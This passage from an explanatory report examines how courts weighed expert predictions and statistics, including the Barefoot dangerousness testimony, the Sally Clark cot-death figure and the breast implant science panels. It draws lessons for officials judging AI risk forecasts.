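We therefore need the base rate to judge an expert who is right one time in three. The expert has considerable skill if 5% of such people would be violent, but none if a third of them would be. In Blackmun's account of the hearing, nobody gave the jurors a base rate. They also had no way of knowing whether a 17% risk would count as "a probability" under the statute.

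The 5% base rate in the invented example is at the low end of the real range. The law professor Slobogin (2025) notes in *Proving the Future in Criminal Cases* that someone who predicted no violence from anyone would be wrong only 5% to 20% of the time, depending on the group. At a base rate of 20%, half of the invented method's flags would be right. The same arithmetic would apply if regulators used a safety test to pick out a few dangerous AI systems among many harmless ones.

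### The Texas follow-up

Texas executed Barefoot in October 1984, so nobody can say how he would have behaved over a long sentence. Texas Defender Service, a nonprofit that represents people on death row, published *Deadly Speculation* in 2004, using the disciplinary records of 155 other Texas prisoners. Its researchers had searched court opinions and asked prosecutors for cases in which a state expert predicted future danger and the jury imposed death. They counted an assault as serious if the victim needed more than first aid.

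| Group | Prisoners | Average time served | Committed a serious assault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executed | 67 | About 12 years | 3 |
| Still on death row | 40 | About 8 years | 3 |
| Death sentence later reduced | 48 | More than 20 years | 2 |
| All | 155 | | 8 (5%) |

None of the 155 killed again, and 31 had no disciplinary violations. The Texas Defender Service concluded that the experts were wrong 95% of the time. The group has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the data came from the state's own records, and a peer-reviewed journal later published a version of the study.

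The most serious limit is that prison may have prevented the violence. Death-row prisoners spent 23 hours a day locked in their cells for at least part of the period. The 48 men with reduced sentences had more freedom and more opportunity for violence, yet only 4% of them committed a serious assault, which suggests that confinement to cells does not fully explain the low rate of violence. But these men still lived under guard and were growing older. Prison records are a fair test of Holbrook and Grigson's claim that their predictions held in prison, but a poor guide to what the same men would have done if free. An earlier study, *Gazing into the Crystal Ball*, followed 92 Texas murderers who received life sentences in place of death between 1974 and 1988. Most were model inmates, but two killed again, one in prison and one outside.

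The 95% also depends on the definition of violence. The Texas statute covered "criminal acts of violence", which could include assaults that caused little injury. Under a broader definition, more of the predictions would count as correct.

The study also has no comparison group, because experts had flagged all 155 prisoners. It therefore can't show whether the experts did better than chance, since a 5% rate would be a sign of skill if the rate among unflagged murderers were 1%. Studies of juries' predictions help to fill this gap. *Probability of Criminal Acts of Violence* (Reidy, Sorensen and Cunningham, 2013) reports figures from the earlier Texas research: about 5.5% of the former death-row prisoners committed a serious assault, compared with 7.5% of murderers whom juries had not judged dangerous. In the paper's own sample of 115 Oregon murderers, juries' predictions of violence were wrong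 90% of the time. About 10% of the murderers committed an assault whether or not the jury had predicted violence, so the predictions carried no information. Juries are not the experts, but these results make it harder to believe that anyone at the trials could tell which prisoners would be violent.

Experts for the defense have a much better record. *Improbable Predictions at Capital Sentencing* (Cunningham and Sorensen, 2010) examined 73 capital defendants for whom defense testimony had indicated that serious prison violence was improbable. None completed a serious assault over an average of 4.4 years. This result proves less than it seems to, because Cunningham had been the expert in these cases, the researchers could not get records for another 94, and anyone who always predicts that a rare event won't happen will nearly always be right.

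### Risk scores and what Slobogin would exclude

Holbrook and Grigson decided for themselves which facts to consider and how to weigh them, a method known as clinical prediction. Researchers have since developed checklists that specify which facts an evaluator considers, and statistical instruments that also specify how much each fact counts. With one instrument, the evaluator scores a person on twelve factors, adds up the points, and looks up how often people with similar scores later offended. A critic can test an instrument's rules, but courts still hear clinical predictions.

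Researchers often summarize an instrument's accuracy as the chance that it gives a randomly chosen reoffender a higher risk score than a randomly chosen non-reoffender. An instrument no better than chance scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1. Slobogin puts most methods between 0.65 and 0.80. The invented method in the table above would score 0.80, counting ties as half, even though five out of six of its flags were wrong. An official who hears that a warning system is "80% accurate" should therefore ask what share of its warnings are correct.

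A tool that works in one setting may fail in another. According to Cunningham and Sorensen, tools that predict violence in the community do not reliably predict serious violence in American prisons, and neither does a diagnosis of sociopathy. *Using Base Rates and Correlational Data to Supplement Clinical Risk Assessments* (2013) instead describes a model built from the prison records of nearly 2,000 capital murderers. The model uses their age, education, earlier imprisonment and gang membership, and is meant to help experts base their judgments on how similar prisoners behaved.

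Slobogin would keep risk evidence out of court unless it passes several tests, most of which a judge can apply without understanding the statistics. The prediction must concern the legally relevant harm and time period. A score for any kind of reoffending over seven years is weak evidence of whether someone will be violent during the few months before trial. The people in the underlying research must resemble the defendant. The method must distinguish risky people from others better than chance, though Slobogin leaves courts to decide how much better. It must also give the judge or jury information they could not work out alone.

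Slobogin would not let an expert say that a defendant will reoffend, or that the risk is "high" unless that word corresponds to a number or a known standard. An expert using a statistical instrument would say that the defendant shares certain characteristics with a group, what percentage range of that group commits a given kind of offense within a given time, and what measures might prevent it. He rejects the objection that group statistics are irrelevant to an individual, because nearly all expertise comes from studying other people. He also opposes letting companies keep their instruments' workings secret, which Wisconsin's supreme court allowed in 2016.

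Someone forecasting an AI catastrophe could not fill in the range in Slobogin's sentence, because there is no group of similar past cases to take it from.

### Why cross-examination was not enough

Barefoot's lawyer asked about the research, but Grigson gave a false answer about his own profession and no witness was there to correct him. The association's brief came more than four years after the verdict, and the psychiatrist who mocked claims of complete certainty testified in 1982, so both reached the judges reviewing the case but not the jurors who had decided it.

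The defense might have done better to ask the psychiatrists how many of their past predictions had come true, a question that Blackmun's account of the cross-examination doesn't mention. Holbrook told the jury that he had taken a job in the prison system partly to check that his opinions were accurate, and Grigson said he had examined between 30,000 and 40,000 people. It was possible to compile a record of how such predictions turned out. In 1988 a Dallas prosecutor sent Grigson an investigator's report on prisoners he had called dangerous, several of whom were causing no trouble, and asked him to keep it confidential. Randall Dale Adams, about whom Grigson had testified, turned out to be innocent of the murder and left prison after more than 12 years without a disciplinary violation. The association eventually expelled Grigson for testifying about people he had not examined.

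Even a well-prepared lawyer faces what Slobogin calls the "99:1 problem". If each side brings one expert, a maverick gets as much attention as a witness who speaks for almost the whole field. Most defendants in these cases also cannot pay for experts who know the research. Slobogin proposes that an independent body evaluate each prediction method once for a whole jurisdiction or, failing that, that a court-appointed expert present the research. Lawyers could then concentrate on checking whether the witness had the facts right and applied the method correctly, a task they are much better equipped for.

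## Sally Clark and the experiments on judges: how courts handle statistics

Unlike Thomas Barefoot's jurors, the English jury that tried Sally Clark, a solicitor, in 1999 received a base rate. It came from a large government-funded study, but a respected doctor misused it in court. The jury convicted Clark of murdering her two baby sons. One statistical error produced a figure that was far too small, and another made that figure look like proof of guilt. AI forecasters and their readers can make both errors too. Researchers have tested how well judges notice such errors and whether training helps.

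### One in 73 million

Christopher Clark died in December 1996, aged 11 weeks, and his brother Harry died in January 1998, aged eight weeks. The pathologist Alan Williams first attributed Christopher's death to a lung infection. After examining Harry, he concluded that somebody had shaken Harry to death and that Christopher's death was also unnatural. According to the Court of Appeal's *Clark, R v* (2003), nobody had noticed any suspicious injury while the boys were alive, so the case depended on the medical evidence, and the doctors disagreed about it.

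The prosecution also called Roy Meadow, a prominent pediatrician. Meadow cited a study of sudden infant death syndrome (SIDS, or cot death), the term for a baby's death that doctors cannot explain. The researchers had sorted families by the mother's age, whether anyone in the home smoked, and whether anyone earned a wage. For a family like the Clarks, with none of the three risk factors, the chance of a cot death was 1 in 8,543. Meadow told the jury to multiply this figure by itself to get the chance of two:

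1/8,543 × 1/8,543 ≈ 1/73,000,000

Britain had about 700,000 births a year, so he said this would happen by chance about once a century. He compared it to backing an 80-to-1 horse in the Grand National four years in a row and winning each time.

The defense did not object to this evidence. One of its experts, Professor Berry, was an editor of the study, and he told the jury that squaring the figure was an illegitimate oversimplification. The judge also warned the jurors that "we do not convict people in these courts on statistics". The jury found Clark guilty by ten votes to two.

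The jurors saw the study's table without the text that explained it. The researchers wrote in that text that they wanted to help direct health care to families at higher risk. They warned that the figures ignored any other factors that might run in families, and that it would be inappropriate to assume maltreatment whenever a second baby died. Both legal teams had the text. A lay reader given a table from an AI forecast can ask for the pages around it, and doesn't need to know statistics to understand warnings like these.

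### Why squaring was wrong

The chance that two events both happen is the chance of the first multiplied by the chance of the second once the first has happened:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

Squaring is correct only if the two deaths are independent, meaning that the first leaves the chance of the second unchanged. Meadow assumed independence when he compared the deaths to the Grand National, since one year's race has almost no effect on the next. But brothers have the same parents, many of the same genes and usually the same home.

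The Royal Statistical Society (2001) objected in a public statement that nobody had offered evidence of independence and that there were strong reasons to doubt it. Unknown genetic or environmental factors could make a second death in the same family much more likely. The error was therefore probably large, and it worked against the defendant. The mathematics magazine Plus reports that Ray Hill of Salford University analyzed the study's data and concluded that cot deaths in one family are certainly not independent.

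If a family that has lost one baby were ten times as likely as a similar family to lose another (an invented figure), the chance of a second death would be about 1 in 854, and the chance of two deaths about 1 in 7.3 million. The Clarks had none of the three risk factors in the table, but Christopher's death was some evidence that they had a risk factor the table did not include.

The Royal Statistical Society's *Letter from the President to the Lord Chancellor* (2002) identified two further problems. The same data was used to choose the characteristics for classifying the family and to estimate the risk for families with those characteristics, which can bias the result. The "once a century" claim also combined the 1 in 73 million figure, which applied only to families without the risk factors, with the 700,000 births across all families.

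The Court of Appeal later noticed a contradiction that took no statistical training to see. When Harry was born, his parents were receiving advice through a program for families who had already lost a baby to cot death. Meadow's figure assumed that these families were in no more danger than similar families who had never lost a child. The court observed that if that were right, the program would be wasted effort. An official can check a forecast in the same way, by asking whether people who know the subject behave as if its assumptions were true.

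### The same assumption in an AI risk model

Most AI risk models also treat the steps they multiply as independent. Suppose that to attack a power grid, an AI agent must write working malware, get it into the control system and keep it hidden until it has done the damage. If experts give each of these three steps a 20% chance, multiplying them gives 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%.

But the experts may have said 20% because they were unsure how good the agents would be. Say there is a 20% chance that the agents are very capable, in which case each step succeeds 80% of the time. Otherwise each step succeeds only 5% of the time. The overall chance for any one step is still 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.05, or 20%. The chance that all three succeed is now:

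0.2 × 0.8³ + 0.8 × 0.05³ ≈ 10%

That is about thirteen times the first answer, although none of the experts' three figures has changed. Very capable agents tend to succeed at everything and weak ones tend to fail at everything, so successes tend to occur together. As in the Clark case, multiplying the figures makes the event look much rarer than it is.

Assuming that steps are independent can also make a danger look too large. Suppose that half of all attackers get into the network, and that half of those then move fast and half move slowly. Fast attackers have a 90% chance of reaching the controls before somebody closes the gap, but only a 10% chance of escaping notice. For slow attackers, the two figures are reversed. Each of the three steps has a 50% chance overall, so a modeler who assumes independence gets 12.5%. The true figure is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 4.5%, because moving fast helps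 attackers reach the controls but also makes them easier to notice.

An official can ask whether each percentage in a model is the chance of that step in general or the chance once the earlier steps have succeeded. The second kind can be multiplied safely. In the first example, those chances are 20%, 65% and 79%, which multiply to the correct 10%. Experts may find these chances harder to estimate, but a modeler who has never asked for them has assumed the steps are independent, perhaps without realizing it.

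### Why a rare event does not prove guilt

The 1 in 73 million was meant to be the chance that a family would suffer two cot deaths. Some newspapers reported it as the chance that Clark was innocent, which would have been wrong even if the figure had been correct. The Royal Statistical Society called this mistake the "prosecutor's fallacy". The jury needed to know how likely it was that a family in which two babies had already died had suffered two cot deaths and not two murders. Both explanations are very unlikely in advance, so the jury needed to compare their probabilities.

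Suppose that Meadow's figure of 1 in 73 million was right. Among 730 million families like the Clarks, about ten would lose two babies to cot death. If one other mother in that population murdered two babies, ten of the 11 mothers with two dead babies would be innocent, so the chance of innocence would be 91%. If ten mothers were murderers, it would be 50%. Meadow's figure is the same in both cases, so a court can't use it to estimate the chance of innocence without a rate for double murder. Medical evidence could then move the odds in either direction.

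Either baby could also have died of an illness that the doctors missed, rather than from murder or cot death. The Court of Appeal pointed out that the jurors had to reach a separate verdict on each boy. If they decided that one death was not a cot death, for whatever reason, the 1 in 73 million figure became irrelevant to the other.

The same mistake is easy to make when a forecast appears to fail. The AI Futures Project's model gave less than a 4% chance to the speedup in AI research that METR's assessment later implied, but this does not make the model 96% likely to be wrong.

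### Two appeals

Clark's lawyers challenged the statistics at her first appeal, in 2000. The judges accepted that the 1 in 73 million figure did not help decide whether the deaths were natural, and called it "merely a distraction". But they thought the exact figure did not matter, since the prosecution was arguing only that repeated cot deaths are very unusual. They upheld the convictions because they considered the rest of the evidence overwhelming.

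The broad point has the same weakness as the precise one, because repeated murders are very unusual too. The Royal Statistical Society complained that the judges had repeated the "once a century" claim uncritically and had settled for written submissions from statistical experts. It asked the Lord Chancellor, the minister responsible for the courts, to ensure that only qualified statisticians present statistical evidence. Such a rule would probably have kept out Meadow's calculation, but it might also have kept out the objection to it at the trial, which came from Berry, a medical witness who knew the study well.

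The evidence that eventually freed Clark was medical. Williams had sent samples from Harry's body for tests, which found the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus* in several places, including the fluid around the brain and spinal cord, which is normally sterile. He told neither the defense nor the prosecution. After the results came to light, a pathologist concluded that Harry had probably died of natural causes. Other experts disagreed, but in January 2003, after Clark had spent more than three years in prison, the Court of Appeal found the convictions unsafe because the jury had not been able to consider this evidence.

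The court heard only brief argument about the statistics, but said the figure probably "grossly" overstated how rare two such deaths are. It said that with full argument it would in all probability have allowed the appeal on this ground as well. It suspected that the racing comparison had greatly affected the jurors despite the judge's warning. In 2005 the General Medical Council struck Meadow off the medical register, but a court restored his registration the following year.

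The jurors had nearly found the missing evidence themselves when they asked during the trial whether there were any blood tests for Harry. The prosecution recalled Williams, who answered accurately but did not mention the abnormal results. He later said he did not report results he considered irrelevant to the cause of death. The court summarized this attitude as "If I can discount it, nobody else need consider it". An official questioning a forecaster should therefore ask for the results that the forecaster saw but decided to ignore. If the forecaster tried six growth curves and published only one, these results would include the other five curves, which may matter more than anything in the published report.

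The Royal Statistical Society's *RSS publishes report on dealing with uncertainty in medical "murder" cases* describes a later effort to prevent similar errors in trials of health workers. Suspicion in these cases often begins with a surprising cluster of deaths, so the society urges both sides to consult professional statisticians.

### How judges perform in surveys and experiments

Chief Justice Rehnquist feared in *Daubert* that some judges would not know what it means for a theory to be falsifiable. Gatowski, Dobbin and colleagues (2001) later found that most did not, in *Asking the gatekeepers*, a survey of a representative sample of 400 American state judges. The judges overwhelmingly supported their role as gatekeepers, but only 5% clearly understood falsifiability and only 4% clearly understood error rates. They gave more weight to general acceptance than to the other *Daubert* factors.

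A judge who can't explain a scientific term may still recognize a bad study. Margaret Bull Kovera and Bradley McAuliff tested more directly whether judges can spot flawed research in an experiment published in 2000. They asked 144 Florida judges to consider an expert's research in an imaginary sexual harassment case. Some judges read about a sound study, and others read a version with a planted flaw, such as a missing control group. Neither the flaws nor being told that the study had passed peer review made a reliable difference to whether the judges would admit the evidence. In a real case, an opposing expert might have pointed out the missing control group, but the experiment suggests that judges often won't notice it unaided.

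In *Inside the Judicial Mind* (2001), Chris Guthrie, Jeffrey Rachlinski and Andrew Wistrich gave federal magistrate judges a problem very similar to the one in the Clark case. A barrel breaks loose at a warehouse and injures someone. Workers secure one barrel in 1,000 carelessly. A carelessly secured barrel has a 90% chance of breaking loose, and a properly secured one has a 1% chance. The judges had to estimate how likely it was that carelessness caused the accident.

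Out of 100,000 barrels, workers secure 100 carelessly, and 90 of these break loose. They secure the other 99,900 properly, and 999 of these break loose. Carelessness is therefore responsible for 90 of 1,089 accidents, or about 8%. Given four ranges for this percentage, about 40% of the judges correctly chose the lowest, 0% to 25%, but another 40% chose the highest, 76% to 100%. The second group had probably confused the chance that a carelessly secured barrel breaks loose, which is 90%, with the chance that a barrel that broke loose had been carelessly secured.

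The same researchers found that an irrelevant number could influence the judges, an effect known as anchoring. All of them estimated damages for a serious injury, but some first ruled on a claim that the case was worth less than $75,000, the minimum for a federal court to hear it. The claim was plainly wrong, yet those judges awarded about $880,000 on average, while the others awarded about $1.25 million. The National Law Review's *The Reference Manual Fails Its Own Test* (2026) notes that the 167 judges in this research were as susceptible to anchoring as laypeople are. An official who has just heard a chief executive put the risk of disaster at 25% may find it hard to assess a figure of 0.3% on its merits.

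Judges look more capable in their written decisions. *The Hidden Daubert Factor* (Meixner and Diamond, 2014) examined 208 federal cases and counted how many words the judges wrote about each consideration. The study defined error-rate analysis broadly, to include any direct assessment of whether a method was valid, even if the judge never mentioned a percentage. By this definition, judges discussed error more often and at greater length than any other *Daubert* factor, and the discussion predicted whether they admitted the evidence.

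This is compatible with Gatowski's 4%. A judge who can't define an error rate can still write several pages on why an expert should have used a control group, particularly after reading the other side's objections. The judges in the two studies also came from different courts. But Meixner and Diamond measured effort, and a long discussion can still be wrong. Together, the studies suggest that before a regulator reads a forecast, somebody with an interest in finding its faults should respond to it in writing, as opposing parties do in court.

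### Does training help?

*Judges and Forensic Science Education* (Garrett, Gardner and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 164 judges from 39 states, all of whom had taken part in National Judicial College programs. On average, the judges estimated that 37.4% of their past cases had involved forensic evidence, such as DNA or fingerprints, but only 29.6% of the judges reported more than a week of training in it. They tended to underestimate the error rates of forensic methods, though much less than laypeople or lawyers do. Judges with more training reported excluding more evidence.

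The training may have made judges stricter, or already sceptical judges may have chosen to take more of it. The survey can't distinguish between the two. It also can't show whether the judges excluded the right evidence, because it relied on their own recollections.

In a 2011 study of American antitrust cases, which concern monopolies and competition, Michael Baye and Joshua Wright instead checked whether the losing side appealed decisions made from 1996 to 2006. The losing side was more likely to appeal decisions that involved complex economic evidence, and less likely to appeal decisions by judges with basic training in economics. The benefit appeared mainly in simpler cases. A short course may therefore be enough to prevent elementary mistakes such as Meadow's, but not enough to help a judge evaluate a complicated model.

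Fewer appeals don't necessarily mean better decisions, however. The losing side might appeal less often because trained judges write more persuasively, or because they reach conclusions that appeals judges with the same training would accept.

*Ideas Have Consequences*, by Elliott Ash, Daniel Chen and Suresh Naidu, examines what else such training does. It compares judges' decisions before and after they attended the Manne Economics Institute for Federal Judges, an intensive course that almost half of all federal judges took between 1976 and 1999. After the course, the judges used more economic language and issued more conservative rulings in economic cases. They ruled against regulatory agencies more often, favored weaker antitrust enforcement and imposed longer criminal sentences.

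Judges from all political backgrounds attended, and the institute admitted them on a first-come, first-served basis, so the course is unlikely to have merely attracted judges who were already changing their views. The study can't establish whether the later rulings were better or worse, since people who disagree about regulation will disagree about that. But it shows that a general course on method can change outcomes in a particular direction. If officials learned about AI forecasting only from AI companies, or only from campaigners who want to halt AI development, they might absorb their teachers' policy views along with real skills.

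### The dispute over the judges' manual

The main textbook for American judges on scientific questions is the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*. The Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' research and education agency, first published it in 1994 and now produces it with the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine. The fourth edition, the first update in about 15 years, appeared on December 31, 2025, with new chapters on artificial intelligence, computer science and climate science.

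According to Eos' *Climate Science Has No Place in Scientific Reference Manual for Judges* (2026), 27 Republican state attorneys general asked the Federal Judicial Center in late January to remove the 90-page climate chapter from its reference manual for judges, calling it "advocacy-based". The center's director replied on February 6 that the center had removed the chapter. Two weeks later, the Attorneys General of 21 States (2026) urged the National Academies to remove it as well, but the academies kept it on their website.

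In July, President Trump ordered officials to examine the academies' federal funding, the journalist Lesley Clark (2026) reported in *National Academies backtracks on disputed climate science chapter, will review process*. The academies took the chapter down on August 7. In *NAS to Conduct Process Review of Chapter in Reference Manual* (2026), the National Academy of Sciences announced an independent review of how the chapter was produced and stressed that the validity of climate science was not under review.

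The chapter matters because cities and states are suing oil companies over climate damage, and judges have to decide how much of the damage they can attribute to particular companies. Jessica Wentz and Radley Horton, who wrote the chapter, are affiliated with climate programs at Columbia University. In a statement quoted in Mogensen's *Top U.S. science advisory body removes climate chapter from judge's manual*, they replied that scientists and judges had peer-reviewed the chapter to the same standards as every other. Eos also spoke to Nancy Gertner, a retired federal judge, who called the removal outrageous and saw no need to give equal time to people who believe the Earth is flat.

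Critics object to the lack of opposing views, and more specifically to the role of Michael Burger. He directs the Columbia center where Wentz and Horton worked on the subject, and is also a lawyer for a firm that represents many of the governments suing oil companies. Pielke (2026), in *"Behind the Scenes" at the National Academies*, quotes emails that Republican staff of the House Judiciary Committee released on September 30. The emails show that the academies first invited Burger to write the chapter and suggested basing it on an article he had co-written. He disclosed his work on the lawsuits, and in March 2023 the Federal Judicial Center told him he should not be an author, but he continued to contribute, in his own words, "behind the scenes".

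Pielke is a committed critic of the chapter, and the committee has its own political aims, but the emails are specific enough to take seriously. Peer review doesn't resolve the concern they raise, because reviewers can't allow for the interests of a contributor they don't know about. The emails don't show any scientific error in the chapter, though. They became public after the academies had taken the chapter down, so they can't have been the public reason for that decision. It is hard to know how much the threat to funding influenced it.

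Each side accuses the other of trying to shape how judges rule. The House Judiciary Committee (2026) alleged in January that climate seminars for judges seemed intended to predispose them toward the plaintiffs. In the National Law Review essay, a forensic accountant argues that judges anchor on an official manual because they trust it, and says that courts have cited this one more than 1,300 times. George Mason University's law school holds the essay's copyright and was for years the home of the economics courses that Ash and colleagues studied.

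Limiting a manual to general method may not protect it from objections. In September, Watts Up With That?'s *Manual for judges saying "How Science Works" is very wrong on climate* (2026) called for the removal of another chapter, on how science works, because it discussed scientific consensus.

Anyone who commissions a guide to AI forecasting will face similar difficulties, since many qualified authors work for AI companies or campaign for regulation, and excluding them all would leave few. The Federal Judicial Center identified Burger's conflict before the chapter was written, but readers learned of his continuing role only when investigators published the emails. A ministry could require a public list of everyone who drafted or edited the text, their employers, clients and funders, and any earlier work reused in it. It could also publish signed objections beside the disputed passages. Justice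 Elena Kagan, who wrote the manual's foreword, told lawmakers in July that she hadn't read the climate chapter, so her foreword was no evidence that the chapter was sound.

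## Silicone breast implants: scientists appointed by the court

Federal rules let American judges appoint their own experts, but few judges do. Joe Cecil of the Federal Judicial Center said in CancerNetwork's *Judges Urged Appoint Their Own Expert Witnesses* that in 1990 his team found far more articles recommending the practice than examples of it. Two judges tried it later that decade, when thousands of women claimed that silicone breast implants had made them ill.

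### Verdicts before studies

The first woman received silicone implants in 1962, fourteen years before the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gained the power to review the safety of new medical devices. Implants already on sale could stay on the market, and manufacturers did not have to submit safety data until 1991. Everyone accepted that implants could rupture or harden. The dispute was over whether they also caused systemic disease, meaning illness throughout the body. Plaintiffs argued that leaking silicone made the immune system attack the body's own tissues, causing lupus and similar connective tissue diseases, or an "atypical" illness with symptoms such as joint pain, rashes and headaches.

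According to Frontline's *Chronology of Silicone Breast Implants*, a San Francisco jury awarded $7.3 million to a woman with connective tissue disease in December 1991. Dow Corning, the largest manufacturer, faced 137 lawsuits at the time and 19,092 three years later. In March 1994 the manufacturers agreed to pay more than $4.2 billion in what was then the largest class-action settlement. Women with listed conditions did not have to prove that implants had caused those conditions.

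The first large study, from the Mayo Clinic, appeared three months after that agreement and found no increased risk of connective tissue disease. In June 1995, a Harvard study of nurses also found no increased risk. By then about 440,000 women had registered for the settlement, far more than the fund could pay, and Dow Corning had filed for bankruptcy.

Dow Corning won eight of the first 15 trials and lost six, with one split decision. But it faced 20,000 lawsuits, so it still had good reason to settle. If it lost 40% of them at an average of $1 million each (a made-up figure for illustration), it would owe $8 billion, whatever later studies found.

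### Four advisers in Oregon

Judge Robert Jones had about 70 of these cases in Oregon. In 1996 the manufacturers asked him to exclude the plaintiffs' experts under Rule 702. *Hall v. Baxter Healthcare Corp* (Jones, 1996) describes how he appointed four technical advisers, covering epidemiology, rheumatology, immunology and chemistry, to help him decide. Technical advisers help the judge understand the evidence and do not testify to a jury.

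The scientists were hard to find, according to *Neutral Science Panels* (Hooper, Cecil and Willging, 2001), an evaluation for the Federal Judicial Center. The judge gave the search to his first cousin, a prominent biochemist, who began with about 75 names. No local toxicologist was able or willing to serve. Most of Oregon's rheumatologists had endorsed a newspaper article denying any link between implants and disease, so the cousin had to recruit one from Seattle.

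At a four-day hearing, the two sides' experts testified field by field, and the lawyers, the advisers and Judge Jones questioned them. Jones then asked the advisers whether each expert had used accepted methods and reliable data, whether these supported the expert's conclusion, and whether the data applied to the disease in dispute. He also asked what other evidence could justify a conclusion if studies of people were missing or inconclusive. An official could ask someone reviewing an AI forecast almost the same questions.

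One of the most revealing questions at the hearing required no scientific expertise to ask. Merwyn Greenlick, the adviser on epidemiology, asked the plaintiffs' epidemiologist, David Goldsmith, how certain he was, from zero to 100%, that implants caused atypical disease. Goldsmith put it below 50%, but Oregon law required the plaintiffs to show that implants more likely than not caused their illnesses.

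Goldsmith later became willing to say "more likely than not", citing a new study with a relative risk of 2.27. Jones noted that the study included only three women with breast implants and that Goldsmith knew its details only from a telephone call. Of 16 earlier studies, only one found a statistical link, with a relative risk of 1.24. By the formula used in the Bendectin case, a relative risk of 1.24 implies about a 19% chance that implants caused a given woman's disease.

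Three advisers found little scientific support for the plaintiffs' experts. Jones considered the advisers' views but made his own decision, excluding the testimony of the plaintiffs' epidemiologists even though Greenlick thought they had generally used their field's normal methods. He postponed the ruling's effect until a national panel reported, and the cases settled before any appeals court could review his approach.

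### The national panel

Judge Sam Pointer of Alabama managed the pretrial stage of the federal implant cases, which eventually numbered more than 27,000. In 1994 he rejected a manufacturer's suggestion of a national panel of neutral experts because he expected it to be expensive and feared that new research would soon make its findings outdated. In 1996 the plaintiffs' lawyers requested a national panel because they feared a series of local ones like Oregon's. This time the manufacturers objected, although Business Insurance's *Judge Convenes Medical Panel to Assess Breast Implant Claims* (1997) later quoted a Dow Corning spokesman as being "all for it". Each side seems to have favored neutral experts when it expected to benefit from them.

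A law professor, a mathematician, a physicist with legal training and three doctors chose the panel. They spoke to hundreds of scientists and ruled out anyone who had studied breast implants, testified about them or taken a public position. Candidates had to sign a form about their financial, personal and professional ties. One candidate reported no conflicts by telephone, then declined to sign because he had testified for a manufacturer six months earlier for a five-figure fee. Screening for conflicts took about half of the selectors' time. All four scientists who served had declined at least once.

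Pointer asked the panelists whether existing research gave "a reliable and reasonable scientific basis" for concluding that implants cause or worsen connective tissue diseases, atypical forms of them, or immune dysfunction. He also asked whether other qualified people could disagree with the panel in a way their colleagues would consider legitimate. This second question helps a lay reader distinguish the panelists' own views from the range of respectable opinion in their fields.

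The panel reported in November 1998. Barbara Hulka, the epidemiologist, found no association between implants and any connective tissue disease. Nancy Kerkvliet, the toxicologist, concluded that in most animal data silicone did not change the incidence or severity of autoimmune disease. Betty Diamond, the immunologist, criticized many of the studies for poor comparison groups and analysis, but found no sign that silicone disrupted women's immune cells. Peter Tugwell, the rheumatologist, noted that many of the reported complaints were common among women in general, and found no pattern distinctive of silicone.

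The parties could challenge the panel throughout. They commented on Pointer's draft questions, presented their own experts at a hearing and submitted more than 35 feet of documents, which Pointer made them rank by importance. After the report, each side could question each panelist for up to three hours, mostly on questions submitted in advance. Eight days of cross-examination followed, videotaped for use in trials across the country.

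Lawyers also asked for the panelists' notes and drafts. Pointer ruled that these were generally open to inquiry, although he limited what the panelists had to hand over. One panelist had expected such requests and deliberately overwritten each draft. Anyone who wants a panel's working papers should therefore say at the start which ones the panel must keep.

| | Oregon advisers | National panel |
|---|---|---|
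| Cases | About 70 | About 27,000 |
| Task | Advise one judge | Give testimony for trials nationwide |
| Duration, including selection | About 4 months | 3 years |
| Cost | About $76,000 | About $940,000, plus nearly $1.2 million for the panelists' lawyers |
| Main funder | The parties | The federal courts, with the parties paying for the lawyers |

The national panel cost far more in total but only about $80 per case, compared with almost $1,100 in Oregon. Most of its members thought they could have finished in a year with firmer deadlines.

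### An answer after most of the money

In June 1999 a committee of 13 scientists at the Institute of Medicine, part of the National Academy of Sciences, reached the same conclusion. It acknowledged that some women with implants were very ill, but said it could "find no evidence that these women are ill because of their implants", according to California Healthline's *Breast Implants*. The committee confirmed that implants could rupture and harden. A British review in 1998 had also found no convincing evidence of disease. Because the three groups reviewed much of the same research, their agreement suggests that the panel had read it correctly, but could not fill gaps in the research.

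Hooper and colleagues report that courts consistently cited the panel's report, together with other reviews, when excluding testimony about systemic disease, and that settlements became smaller. A defense lawyer told them that the report gave judges without scientific training the courage to rule. But in January 1999 a federal jury in Washington awarded $10 million to a woman with implants, after the judge had kept the panel's findings out of the trial. The judge later overturned the award because it had no reliable scientific basis.

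But the panel came too late to guide most of the payments. The Gray Sheet's *Global Breast Implant Settlement Science Panel Will Provide Opinions in Opt-Out Cases* explained, when Pointer created the panel, that it was for women who had opted out of the main settlement. Four months before the panel reported, Dow Corning had also agreed to pay $3.2 billion. Some lawyers thought anticipation of the report had encouraged that deal.

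If the court had appointed its panel in 1992, the panel would have lacked the evidence to determine whether implants cause autoimmune disease. In February of that year, the FDA's own advisory panel concluded that nobody had established a link. It recommended restricting the use of implants and studying the risk in large groups of women. Manufacturers had sold implants for thirty years without anyone doing the research that could have settled the question.

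### Objections to the panel

Some plaintiffs' lawyers thought the panel lacked essential expertise. None of its members had studied silicone, and it had no pathologist or polymer chemist. The selectors had wanted outsiders because many of those who knew the subject best had already taken sides. The panelists could still question the parties' experts, and one defense lawyer said these experts made admissions in front of fellow scientists that they would not normally make to opposing lawyers. Panelists may only need to know a subject well enough to notice an evasive answer.

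The plaintiffs also found that one panelist had asked manufacturers to help fund a medical conference unrelated to implants. The panelist had disclosed $5,000 from one company but not $500 from another, and had accepted $750 for attending a half-day conference. The second company's foreign subsidiary was funding work by a statistician on the panelist's team, whom nobody had screened for conflicts of interest. The plaintiffs asked Pointer to dismiss all four panelists and withdraw their report.

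Pointer refused because he found the panelist's work unbiased, and he said he had deliberately allowed contact with manufacturers on other subjects. He still let the plaintiffs cross-examine the panelist about the payments. The payments were a weak reason to discard the report, since they were small and the other three panelists had reached the same conclusion. But a better procedure could have prevented the dispute. The conflict form told panelists to report any changes to the selectors, who had since disbanded.

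A harder problem is that a panel's neutrality may lead people to trust it more than its findings justify, even though it can review only the studies that somebody has chosen to fund. Diana Zuckerman, a researcher who sided with the women, told CBS News that it would be misleading to say the report showed no problems, because its real answer was "We don't know". *Expert Games in Silicone Gel Breast Implant Litigation* objects more generally that appointed panels are a formulaic solution that neglects the circumstances in which scientific evidence is produced.

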